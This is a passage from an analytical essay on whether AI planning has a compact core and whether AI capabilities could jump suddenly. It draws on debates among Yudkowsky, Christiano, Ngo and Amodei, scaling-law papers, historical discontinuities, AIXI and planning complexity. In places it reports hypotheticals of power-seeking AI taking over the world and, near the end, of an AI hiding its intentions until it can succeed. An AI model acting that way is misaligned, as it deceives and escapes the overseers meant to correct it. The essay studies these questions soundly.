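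The second reason is that AI might be like a machine with a missing gear. Researchers could have a powerful computer and every part but one, and still have a system that hardly works. Once someone added the last part, the system could use all of that computing power at once. Christiano said he wasn't sure he understood this view, and asked for historical examples. He thought people had usually discovered the important insights long before they were needed, or had found a weak version first and improved it over many years.

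People also tend to work around a missing part. If a factory lacked only a conveyor belt, its workers would carry the goods by hand. Adding the belt would raise output, but not from zero. The missing-gear argument is more convincing for parts that have no substitute, even a poor one. The two sides disagree about whether good planning has such a part, so the comparison with machines can't settle the question.

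Christiano's argument also depends on people searching hard for improvements. In a financial market, bargains disappear quickly because many traders are looking for them. If AI research were equally competitive, a large, easy improvement would not go unused for long, and developers would find weaker versions of it early. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison with markets held nearly that well for AI.

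He also gave a reason why people might not be using the slightly worse version. In 2021 he said it would not surprise him if the world ended before anyone sold self-driving cars on the mass market. In the scenarios he considered most likely, AI companies could build a prototype driver if they took the time, but society would have serious questions about allowing it on the roads. Meanwhile, the same technology would become powerful enough to destroy the world. In that case, ability could grow gradually while output hardly changed, and a forecast in terms of output would miss that growth.

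Yudkowsky expected less than about five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if its makers ran it with much more computing power. Christiano's interval instead separates two levels of economic growth, but it is also a matter of years, so the two men differed less on timing than the words "slow" and "fast" suggest. They disagreed more about how much useful AI people would have seen by then.

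### Planning by degrees

Christiano's argument would apply to almost any technology, while Ngo's was about planning in particular. He told Yudkowsky that a system can have "a little bit of" reasoning about how to affect the world, or a lot of it, and that training data might explain the difference.

He thought the same about modelling the world. Physics equations that barely differ from maths problems are at one end of the scale, and people moving around in physical bodies are at the other. An AI system that looks for patterns in particle collider data is much nearer the first end. A scientist who runs experiments has to affect the world somewhat more, but still far less than the head of a company, who also needs long-term memory, motivation and the ability to stay coherent for years.

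Ngo meant his AI scientist, which loses track of long projects, to show what a little planning might look like. Yudkowsky said that developers could impose such a limit deliberately, by restricting how much of the past a system can attend to and relaxing the restriction only as far as the task requires. He considered this an obvious precaution, but thought that even all the obvious precautions together would not make the system safe. For instance, information about the past could leak through some other part of its memory. Ngo expected that nobody would need to impose the limit, because the system would not develop a long attention span if it brought no advantage in training.

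Yudkowsky replied that how much influence a system has on the world matters less than what it needs to have any. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine would not be much different from asking them for a hundred million. Nearly all the work is in developing the biology, chemistry and machinery needed for the first dose. Similarly, a system that can plan one experiment might already have most of what it needs to plan a career. Ngo agreed about the vaccine, but said he was also assuming that planning does come in small amounts.

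The vaccine example shows that some abilities need a lot in place before they work at all. But people protected themselves against smallpox with material from cowpox sores about a century before anyone discovered viruses. This method did part of the same job, less well, and needed none of the same facilities. Someone who wants to show that planning needs a lot in place first would have to show that no weaker form of planning can do part of the job without it. Ngo's AI scientist looks like a candidate for such a weaker form.

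Yudkowsky described an intermediate kind of planner that would reason about consequences in only one field, which its developers had programmed in advance, and only in a part they could separate from the rest of the system. Ngo preferred to say that such a system has a shallow understanding of how to cause things, much as Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had a shallow understanding of language. They roughly agreed on how to recognise such a system. If it has only memorised shallow patterns, it should fail on a problem slightly outside its training data.

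Yudkowsky then gave an example that supported his view. He said that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown that multiplying 27 by 18 is very close to finding the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, though he would have liked to say that a language model could learn the first without the second. This is some evidence that models learn patterns that apply beyond the exact problems they practised. But the rectangle problem is the same multiplication with a few words added, and a planner that went from chemistry experiments to running a company would have to generalise much further.

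Ngo's warning that people lump abilities together when they don't know the mechanisms applies here too. The reader who questioned the argument from car design also thought Yudkowsky was imagining a single scale that ranks abilities by how deeply they solve problems, so that a system far enough along it could take over the world. The reader agreed that this would follow if such a scale existed, but saw no reason to think it did. If there are many scales, a system could be far ahead of people on several and still be a poor planner.

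### A pile of hacks can still be powerful

The commenter under Taylor's post who expected "a pile of hacks" still expected AI to be capable, and was quite confident that the opaque subsystems would pull ahead because systems that learn how to learn would work. The subsystems would not need a new kind of reasoning. They might do the same sort of learning and planning as known methods, but nobody could easily tell which algorithm was running. The commenter thought they would get ahead by rapidly and repeatedly improving AI algorithms, without ever finding a compact core.

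On this account, progress comes in many small steps, but the steps could follow one another very quickly. To an outside observer, a thousand small improvements in a month might look like one large one. The commenter also thought a subsystem might eventually end up "hacking itself to death" because it lacked good reasoning to guide it. This leaves a small role for something like a core, since a growing collection of hacks may need a way to decide which ones to keep.

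Taylor's post contained a milder version of the idea. Some of MIRI's theoretical work dealt with logical uncertainty, or how to reason about facts that one could in principle calculate but hasn't had time to. Taylor noted that Monte Carlo tree search already handles part of this problem when it estimates how good a chess or Go position is, without a full theory behind it. Later algorithms might handle larger parts in the same informal way. Researchers would then build good consequentialist reasoning piece by piece, with a practical understanding of each one. Taylor, who was somewhat confused about the details, reported that MIRI had a strong intuition that this would not happen.

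Yudkowsky accepted that in mathematics, enough breadth and computing power might make up for a lack of depth. He thought a system that never understood mathematics as deeply as people do might still prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by using a very large memory for shallow patterns and a very deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. He did not think the same approach would extend to alignment research, which he considered a very different kind of problem.

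### What developers see in their models

The most prominent recent objection to the simple picture comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* criticised the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thought the argument's supporters had mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. One of their hidden assumptions, he wrote, was that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. He said Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex, and cited the company's work on introspection and on the personas a model can take on.

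More than a decade of working with AI systems had also made Amodei sceptical of predictions from first principles, especially about how a model will generalise over millions of environments. He still took the risk of power-seeking seriously, but thought there was a more moderate and robust argument for worrying about it.

Amodei sees a smooth increase in AI's abilities behind the public excitement and disappointment. Lockwood, who annotated passages from Amodei's essay on his website, described this progress as jagged close up and smooth from a distance. He compared it with Moore's law, the observation about the growth of computing power, which he said people had reinterpreted so that it would still hold. The comparison is a fair warning, because almost any series of jumps looks smooth over a long enough period. Smooth progress can still be fast, and Amodei thinks AI might be only a year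 or two from building its next generation on its own.

Readers discussing *On the Adolescence of Technology* disagreed about whether Amodei had described his opponents fairly, and one rejected the charge that he had attacked a straw man. Amodei's word "necessarily" does describe a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky told Ngo that very little is necessary across all possible designs. But Amodei's evidence also bears on Yudkowsky's weaker claim about what training usually produces. If training tends to make AI systems choose as though they had one set of preferences, we would expect their choices to become somewhat more consistent with a single set as the systems improve.

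A critic answered that we can learn little from current models because they are not very powerful. Competition for resources shapes markets, biology and computer security, and the critic thought it would shape powerful AI too. The critic argued that a system that shows no tendency to seek power in any form won't be strong enough to do what people want. Even if somebody built a strong system without this tendency, somebody else could build a stronger one that has it, probably with less effort.

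Another reader defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. One kind of agent looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is one of them. A second kind has been trained to do the things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world and be no more moved by it than most people are. The reader called the second agent's way of thinking "shaped cognition", which is close to what other researchers call learned heuristics. To the reader, language models seemed to rely mostly on shaped cognition, and there was no strong argument that developers could not keep them that way.

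Research on human expertise supports part of this defence. According to the same reader, novices in most established fields try to work everything out from consequences and make many mistakes, while experts see the right move at once. But the reader also thought that people could not have landed on the Moon without consequentialist reasoning. The critic was unconvinced by the example of experts, and said to look instead at areas with fierce competition, few limits on time or resources, and room for extreme success. A third participant objected to the whole appeal to economics and biology, because a theory that is useful there may not hold for AI, and nobody had measured how closely it fits.

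If the theory applies only to systems more powerful than today's, as the critic replies, then evidence from today's models doesn't count against it. But its supporters need to say how powerful, or else no observation made as systems improve could count against it either. Their claim that a planner will beat a system of trained responses is easier to check, since researchers can compare the two on the same task.

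The comparison may not produce a clear winner, because the two kinds of thinking depend on each other. As Amodei's defender pointed out, trained responses seem to involve some local reasoning about consequences, and people reasoning about consequences rely on trained judgement to decide which strategies to consider. A chess grandmaster recognises a few promising moves at sight and then calculates where they lead. Calculating one move further, or in a few more positions, can make her play slightly better.

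## From a simple core to sudden gains

A grandmaster who calculates one move further uses the same procedure as before and plays slightly better. Planning could therefore have a simple core and still improve gradually. It could also improve suddenly without a simple core. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Progress is lumpy | Progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| There is a simple core | Nobody has the core yet, but AI models already know a great deal and computers are fast. One laboratory finds the core, and within weeks its system plans well in nearly every field. | Researchers find the core early, but computers are too slow to run it on large problems. Planning improves each year as chips get cheaper. |
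| There is no simple core | Planning consists of hundreds of skills. One company trains a model with a hundred times more computing power than anyone has used before, and most of the skills improve at once. | Planning consists of hundreds of skills. Developers improve a few of them each month, and no single improvement matters much. |

Chess comes close to the top right-hand case. Programs already searched through possible sequences of moves in the 1980s, and they kept improving as computers got faster and programmers got better at scoring positions. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological trends, found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

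Anyone who infers a jump from a core therefore needs a further premise. There are several candidates.

### A part that multiplies the others

Suppose a planner's usefulness is the product of three scores between 0 and 1, for its world model, its memory and its search. If the first two are each 0.9 and search is only 0.01, the product is about 0.008. Raising search to 0.9 brings it to about 0.73, a ninetyfold gain. If usefulness were the average of the three scores instead, the same change would raise it from 0.60 to 0.90. So a core that multiplies the value of the other parts could produce a very large gain if it arrives last.

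In a passage on Issa Rice's wiki, Hanson described a version of this in which AI researchers collect simple, general tools until a few obvious combinations of them can do most jobs in the economy. The team that found the last tool might then have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Hanson did not expect this to happen, but he accepted that neither view could easily be proven wrong.

But multiplication only makes a jump bigger and doesn't explain why there is one. If search improves from 0.01 to 0.02, then to 0.04 and so on, the product also doubles each time, without a sudden break. For a sudden gain, the last part has to go from nearly useless to good in a single step. This might happen if researchers discovered it as one idea. But as the wiki points out, evolution found whatever makes humans intelligent by blind search, so neural network training might find a core in a similar way.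 The core could then take shape over many training runs, without any moment of discovery.

AI Impacts also objects that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are rare. To be persuaded, the group would want a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

### Reliability on long tasks

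A small improvement can also matter a great deal when a task has many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The system has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps at p = 0.99, and one of about 693 steps at p = 0.999.

Now imagine a system that makes half as many mistakes each year, and a test that consists of 200-step tasks.

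| Year | Mistakes per step | Steps at 50% success | Score on 200-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 17 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2% | 34 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1% | 69 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 277 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.125% | 554 | 78% |

In this example, the length of task the system can manage (its time horizon) doubles every year. Someone who saw only the test scores might think that the system had learned almost nothing for two years and then had a breakthrough. The same pattern could occur without a core, because better heuristics would reduce mistakes just as well.

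A core could help by adding the kind of error repair that Soares considered essential to a reliable plan. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and repairs none, has a 50% chance of getting through about 69 steps without a mistake. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected mistake, and it can get through about 693 steps with the same chance of success. If it catches and repairs 99%, it can get through about 6,930. Developers who added a good checking procedure to a system without one might very quickly see it complete tasks ten times longer.

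This calculation is generous because it assumes the system catches every kind of mistake equally well. A system that has misunderstood its instructions will probably misunderstand them again when it checks its work. Suppose a fifth of its mistakes are of this kind and it catches none of them, though it still catches 90% of the rest. The remaining error rate is then 0.28%, and the system manages about 247 steps. Checking can also improve gradually, and a system that catches half of its mistakes manages 138 steps.

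A jump in test scores might not mean a jump in anything people care about. Some jobs, though, may be worthless unless someone finishes them, just as a boat that can nearly reach the next island is no use for getting there. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical gun that is a hundred times more useful if it fires at just over 500 metres per second than at just under. Makers whose guns reached only 100 metres per second would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster one. The speed of guns might then jump, but their value for money would not, because buyers would pay so much more. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

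Christiano's point about slightly worse systems applies here too, since an engineer could check the work of a 60-step system every 60 steps. This works less well for jobs that nobody can check along the way.

### Many fields at once

A jump in one field barely changes a broad measure of progress. If a system is scored in a hundred fields and gains 50 points in one, its average rises by half a point. A core that helped with planning in every field could raise all the scores together. *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* gives this as its reason for expecting sudden progress.

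For this to happen, the system must be ready to use the core in many fields at the same time. EMYCIN, for example, had a general method of reasoning but needed new rules for each field. Suppose a core adds 50 points in a field only once the system has enough knowledge of that field, and the system reaches this threshold in ten of the hundred fields each year. The average then rises by 5 points a year for ten years. Language models already contain some knowledge of nearly every field, so this objection is weaker for them than it was for expert systems, but it still applies to knowledge that people gain mainly through practice.

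Past jumps in language models' test scores may not be good evidence for this route either. The commenter who questioned the grokking graph also cited a paper on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. By the commenter's account, the paper suggests that most of the sudden improvements came from how researchers scored the tests, and that finer measurements show smoother progress. In the 200-step example, a test that gives no credit for getting 150 steps right will hide most of the improvement until late.

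### Spare computing power

Finding the right design for an AI system usually takes far more computing power than training one system, and training takes far more than running it. Whoever found the core would therefore have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies almost immediately. Computers might also already be much faster than the core needs, in which case the first system to use it could be far more capable than anything before it.

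AI Impacts thinks that copying software can make an existing jump in progress larger but does not cause one. When a company releases a better audio player, it can install the program on millions of machines, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts makes a similar point about faster hardware. If more computing power brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it by the time they approach human-level AI. The exception would be a new algorithm that suddenly lets them use hardware in a way that no earlier method could.

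This route therefore depends more on a core than the reliability route does, and the core has to be one that nobody has yet. AI Impacts mentions the possibility that deep learning is already the one algorithm needed and requires only more hardware and adjustment. In that case, developers have been using the core for years, and further progress will come mainly from adding computing power. One would normally expect that progress to be gradual, although some people argue that gains from hardware could be sudden too.

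Spare computing power is more of a concern if Byrnes is right that today's language models lack the core. The chips that developers buy to train language models would probably be available for a better method too. The more chips they buy before somebody finds that method, the bigger the jump could be. But the method might need different hardware, or years of adjustment before it used existing hardware well.

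### Small jumps inside a smooth curve

A smooth curve can be made of many small jumps, so smooth progress may not count against sudden gains as much as it has seemed to so far. As developers train larger networks on more data, the networks' average prediction error, or loss, falls along a predictable curve called a scaling law. Yet researchers have reported that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for both.

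They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a given skill or not. It learns the most useful skills first, and the frequency with which each skill is useful follows a power law. If the skills are numbered from most to least useful, skill k helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly on the predictions that need the others. Adding up their shares gives

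L(n) − L(∞) ∝ Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n ≈ n^−α / α,

where L(n) is the loss after n skills and L(∞) is the loss once the network has learned all of them. For example, if α = 1, a network that knows twice as many skills has half as much loss left to remove. Each skill arrives all at once, but later skills are needed less often, so the total falls smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem. They gave small neural networks strings of ones and zeros, together with a signal that selected one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to output whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even, but it wasn't told which three. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly and learned the common ones first, while their average loss followed a smooth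 power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data are designed to suit it.

The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues tested models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens, on about 10 million tokens of text. The average loss of the six smallest models fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which means that doubling a model's size removes about 6% of the remaining loss. The largest model did not fit the curve. Predictions for some tokens improved sharply at one model size, but predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes. The researchers took this to mean that most predictions use many skills. They acknowledged that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual at every level, and that some of the sharp changes could be noise because they had only one training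 run for each size.

They also tried to find the skills by grouping predictions that would change the smallest model's parameters in similar ways. In one group, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

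If the theory is right, we can learn little from smooth loss curves about whether a model could suddenly acquire a core. A skill affects loss in proportion to how often it helps predict text. Planning a year-long project might help with very few tokens, so a model could learn to do it with hardly any visible change in loss, even though the skill would be very valuable for things other than predicting text. But the theory gives no reason to think that planning is a single skill. If it uses hundreds of skills, planning will improve gradually unless the model learns most of them at about the same time or one of them makes the rest much more useful.

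Later researchers have revised the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls as networks get larger, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. Its alternative, the Domino model, seems to fit published results better on this point, though the paper does not claim that the model fully describes scaling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the original theory to explain why a larger network helps less when new training text is scarce. Network size and the amount of text both limit how many skills a network can learn.

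Michaud and colleagues had treated the skills as independent, though they suspected this was wrong. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, let skills build on one another. For instance, learning to calculate x⁸ directly may be hard, but it is easy for a system that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times. In their account, a network tends to learn a skill earlier if many examples require it and if the skills it already has make the new one easier. They trained a network on 64 subtasks similar to those of Michaud and colleagues. The fall in average loss was 22.6 times more spread out than the typical fall on a single subtask.

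Another experiment by Minniti and colleagues bears on Yudkowsky's expectation that training finds shared patterns before separate tricks. They created pairs of problems in which the answer to a "parent" problem was an ingredient of the answer to a "child" problem. When the network met child problems 1.1 times as often as parent problems, it learned the parents first, and its loss was consistent with building on them. When it met child problems five times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently by direct shortcuts. These were tiny networks and artificial problems, but the result suggests that, even for the same set of problems, Yudkowsky's expectation might hold or fail depending on how often each problem appears in training.

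Other explanations of scaling laws don't rely on discrete skills. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of the loss to features interfering with one another, because a language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions. A wider network has more dimensions and so makes smaller errors. Its layers also reduce error by averaging, much as several rough measurements give a better estimate than one. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* tries to unite the two approaches. It suggests that learning looks like acquiring a series of separate skills for some kinds of data and like gradually fitting a smooth shape for others. Both mechanisms produce a smooth curve, so researchers would have to look at individual abilities during training to tell which one is at work.

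### How often technologies jump

Other technologies give some idea of how common large jumps are. AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have caused one, found historical data on related measures, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was.

The survey, last substantially updated in April 2020, covered 38 trends. AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to more than a hundred years. Many were in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events caused a jump larger than a hundred years and clearly outside the trend. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

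*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several of the ten. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner in 1909. But planes could not cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By the time two pilots managed this in 1919, planes were fast enough to cross at about four times the record liner's speed. Intercontinental missiles caused another jump, in how fast a weapon could cross the ocean. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far, so the first one to succeed was bound to be far faster than any plane. Anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump.

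Those two jumps work like the 200-step test, because steady improvement in one respect suddenly mattered once range was no longer a barrier, and neither needed a new core. Nuclear weapons fit the hypothesis better. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and by the time people understood that they were possible, they were already worth spending a fortune on. An undiscovered core that could use existing computers would be similar. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

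Across the 38 trends, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of progress on average, but occurred only about once per trend per thousand years. If AI goes through centuries' worth of ordinary progress in a decade, the share of progress that comes from jumps is a better guide than the number of jumps per year. Even that share suggests that most progress will come without large jumps.

Grace also found that jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. By analogy, a jump on one AI test would be less surprising than a jump in AI's overall usefulness. Jumps tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of them this coincided with a discontinuity.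 A sudden gain in AI might therefore signal faster progress afterwards.

The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition accuracy, had no discontinuities of more than ten years. Both measure narrow abilities, and the image data covers only 2010 to 2012, so they are weak evidence about general planning. Grace left open whether new insights cause jumps more often than steady work on known methods does, which is the question most relevant to a simple core. AI Impacts concluded that no argument it had seen justified expecting a large jump for AI that could match people in general more than for other technologies, though it considered the question open.

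### Does the case for danger depend on a jump?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Some critics thought its argument relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complained that the book only partly explained some of its premises. She originally said the argument depended on "FOOM", the idea that an AI would improve itself to overwhelming power extremely quickly.

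She withdrew that wording in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review. She said she had considered several weaker terms but had ended up with the most extreme one, which was not accurate. She still thought that the book's story made sense only with a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human abilities and the systems before it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but very fast. An AI that improved itself could get better quickly without any single step being large.

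Yudkowsky's earlier arguments do not all require a jump. When Tallinn asked him about this in 2021, he was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could improve itself into a superintelligence. He was less certain about a separate possibility, that performance might rise steeply before then as developers added computing power. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued that people must get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. This argument does not require a jump, since there is a first time even if AI reaches that level gradually.

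Another defence of the book, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, argued that a race to superintelligence will go well only if several claims are all true, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance, and that he had not been arguing against one. He also denied believing that everything will be fine as long as AI keeps improving at the current rate. He is right that this defence supports less than the book's title claims, but a 10% chance of ruin would justify serious precautions even if progress were gradual.

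Collier's objection is harder to answer when it concerns what developers can learn along the way. If the last harmless system is almost the same as the first dangerous one, tests on the harmless system should reveal a good deal about the dangerous one. Yudkowsky doubts this because an AI's behaviour could change even if its abilities barely did. He told Tallinn that an AI might hide its intentions until it was confident of succeeding. A slightly weaker system with the same goals would then behave well because it expected to fail, while the slightly stronger one would act. For this to happen, the weaker system must already plan well enough to see that it should wait. Developers could notice the problem earlier if less capable systems tried to hide their intentions and did it badly.

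## Is good planning compact in theory?

The best formal evidence for a simple core of consequentialist reasoning is AIXI, the imaginary agent that Ruthenis's critic brought up. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter invented AIXI to give a complete mathematical definition of an ideal agent that can learn and plan in any environment a computer could simulate.

### An ideal planner in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the definition in a single line. AIXI acts in turns. On turn k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. Its life ends after turn m. It chooses

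```
a_k = argmax over a_k  Σ over o_k, r_k  ...  max over a_m  Σ over o_m, r_m
          [ r_k + ... + r_m ]  ×  Σ over q of 2^(−length of q)
```

where q ranges over every program that, given the actions a_1 to a_m, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o_1, r_1 to o_m, r_m.

Each q is a guess about what sort of world AIXI is in. The weight 2^(−length) favours short guesses. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's original paper, explains such weights with coin flips. If a computer reads fair coin flips as its program, it will run a particular 10-bit program one time in 1,024. It will run a particular 20-bit program about one time in a million, so AIXI gives that program about a thousandth of the weight of the 10-bit one. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ over observations and rewards averages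 over what the world might do next, and each "max" picks the best action. The two alternate because AIXI will see each result before it acts again.

Suppose AIXI is on its last turn and can press a left or a right button. Only two programs still fit its experience. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and a 12-bit program predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left. If the longer program predicted 5 for right, the expected reward for right would be 1, and AIXI would press right.

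AIXI uses the same loop as the route planner, but instead of being given a map, it builds its own model of its environment by discarding every program that its experience contradicts. The formula covers learning as well as planning, which is more than the simple-core hypothesis requires. Hutter saw no reason why ideal rational behaviour shouldn't have a short description, though he expected human intelligence to be messier. He pointed out that the rule z → z² + c generates endlessly detailed fractals and that a compact physical theory underlies all of chemistry.

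No computer can run AIXI. There are infinitely many programs to consider, some of them run forever without producing the next output, and no general method can identify which ones. At best, a computer could keep improving its answer, though nobody would know when the answer had become right. Hutter thought AIXI could be approximated this way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the standard version with an unlimited future cannot. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good, which is very hard to establish. The paper also showed that a modified version can be approximated this way if it values the future differently and accepts an action that is almost the best.

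Researchers have built much cruder approximations of AIXI. One learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. It replaced the sum over all programs with a data-compression method, and the full search with sampling. So AIXI shows that good planning has a short description if computing power is unlimited, but not how much anyone has to add to make that description usable. It also gives some support to Hanson's emphasis on content, because AIXI begins with no knowledge at all. Hutter remarked that a robot with AIXI for a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

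### What plain search costs

The route planner needs no infinite sums, but its 4ⁿ sequences of n moves soon become too many to search. At a billion sequences a second, a full search takes:

| Moves ahead | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 40 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

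Short additions to the program can greatly reduce the search. The trillion sequences of 20 moves end at only 441 different street corners, so a planner that stores one good route to each corner and drops the others has very little to compute. Splitting the trip also helps, but it requires knowing where to split it. If the best route is known to cross a certain bridge halfway, the planner can plan two trips of ten moves, which takes about two million sequences instead of a trillion.

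Street corners are an easy case because there are so few of them. In many planning problems, a situation is a combination of facts. STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, describes the world as a list of facts that can be true or false. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, which are facts the action makes true or false. For example, opening a door might require the robot to be at the door and have the key. Twenty facts allow about a million situations, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰.

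Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan leads from a given start to a given goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, though the time needed may grow much faster. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

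Planning can be hard partly because the shortest plan can be extremely long. Suppose a row of 30 switches works like a car's mileage counter. You can turn a switch on only when all the switches to its right are on, and doing so turns those off. Getting from all off to all on takes 2³⁰ − 1 steps, or about a billion, even though the rules fit on a page.

The procedure that shows the problem is in PSPACE is very short. To check whether B can be reached from A in 1,024 steps, it tries every possible situation as a halfway point and checks whether each half can be done in 512 steps. It splits those halves in the same way, and after ten halvings only single steps remain, which are easy to check. It only has to store about ten halfway points at a time. But with 20 facts there are about a million candidates for each halfway point, so the search could take longer than the age of the universe. Bylander's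 theorem is therefore no evidence that a planner can't be short, though it is evidence against one that is fast on every problem.

He found that the problem stays this hard even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, whatever kind of planner one uses. It becomes easy only under severe restrictions, such as when every action has a single effect and never requires anything to be false. A slightly modified version of a classic block-stacking puzzle meets these restrictions, and one can always solve it by taking all the stacks apart and then building the new ones from the table up. The exact difficulty is still unknown when every action has one precondition and one effect. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a computer search lasting about two weeks to show that no such puzzle with six facts, and therefore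 64 possible situations, needs more than 39 steps.

Bylander thought that intractable theories can't explain intelligence, because no creature has time for intractable computations. He deliberately set aside heuristic methods, which solve most cases quickly but fail on some, though people would expect a capable planner to use them. A planner can be fast in practice if its problems have some structure to exploit. Planning theorists have already named a few kinds of structure, such as goals that can be reached one after another without undoing the earlier ones. A short planner could exploit them all if a handful of such structures turned up everywhere from chemistry to company management, but a good planner would need a long list of tricks if every field had its own, as the block puzzle does. Complexity theory doesn't settle which is true of our world.

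### Why a very powerful predictor must be complicated

A planner also has to predict, and here there is a theorem that seems to count directly against a simple core. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that see the start of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and try to guess the next digit. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any program that can learn *every* sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. In symbols,

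K(p) > n − c,

where p is the predictor and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n.

The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. If the predictor always predicts 0, the sequence is all ones. If it always predicts that the last digit will repeat, the sequence alternates. The sequence is hardly more complicated than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each answer. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI isn't a program that a computer can run.

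Legg extended the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. He also proved that, for levels of complexity above roughly 1,000 bits, mathematicians could never prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that level. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. If he is right, it would be harder to work out the theory of good reasoning before building it, as MIRI hoped to do.

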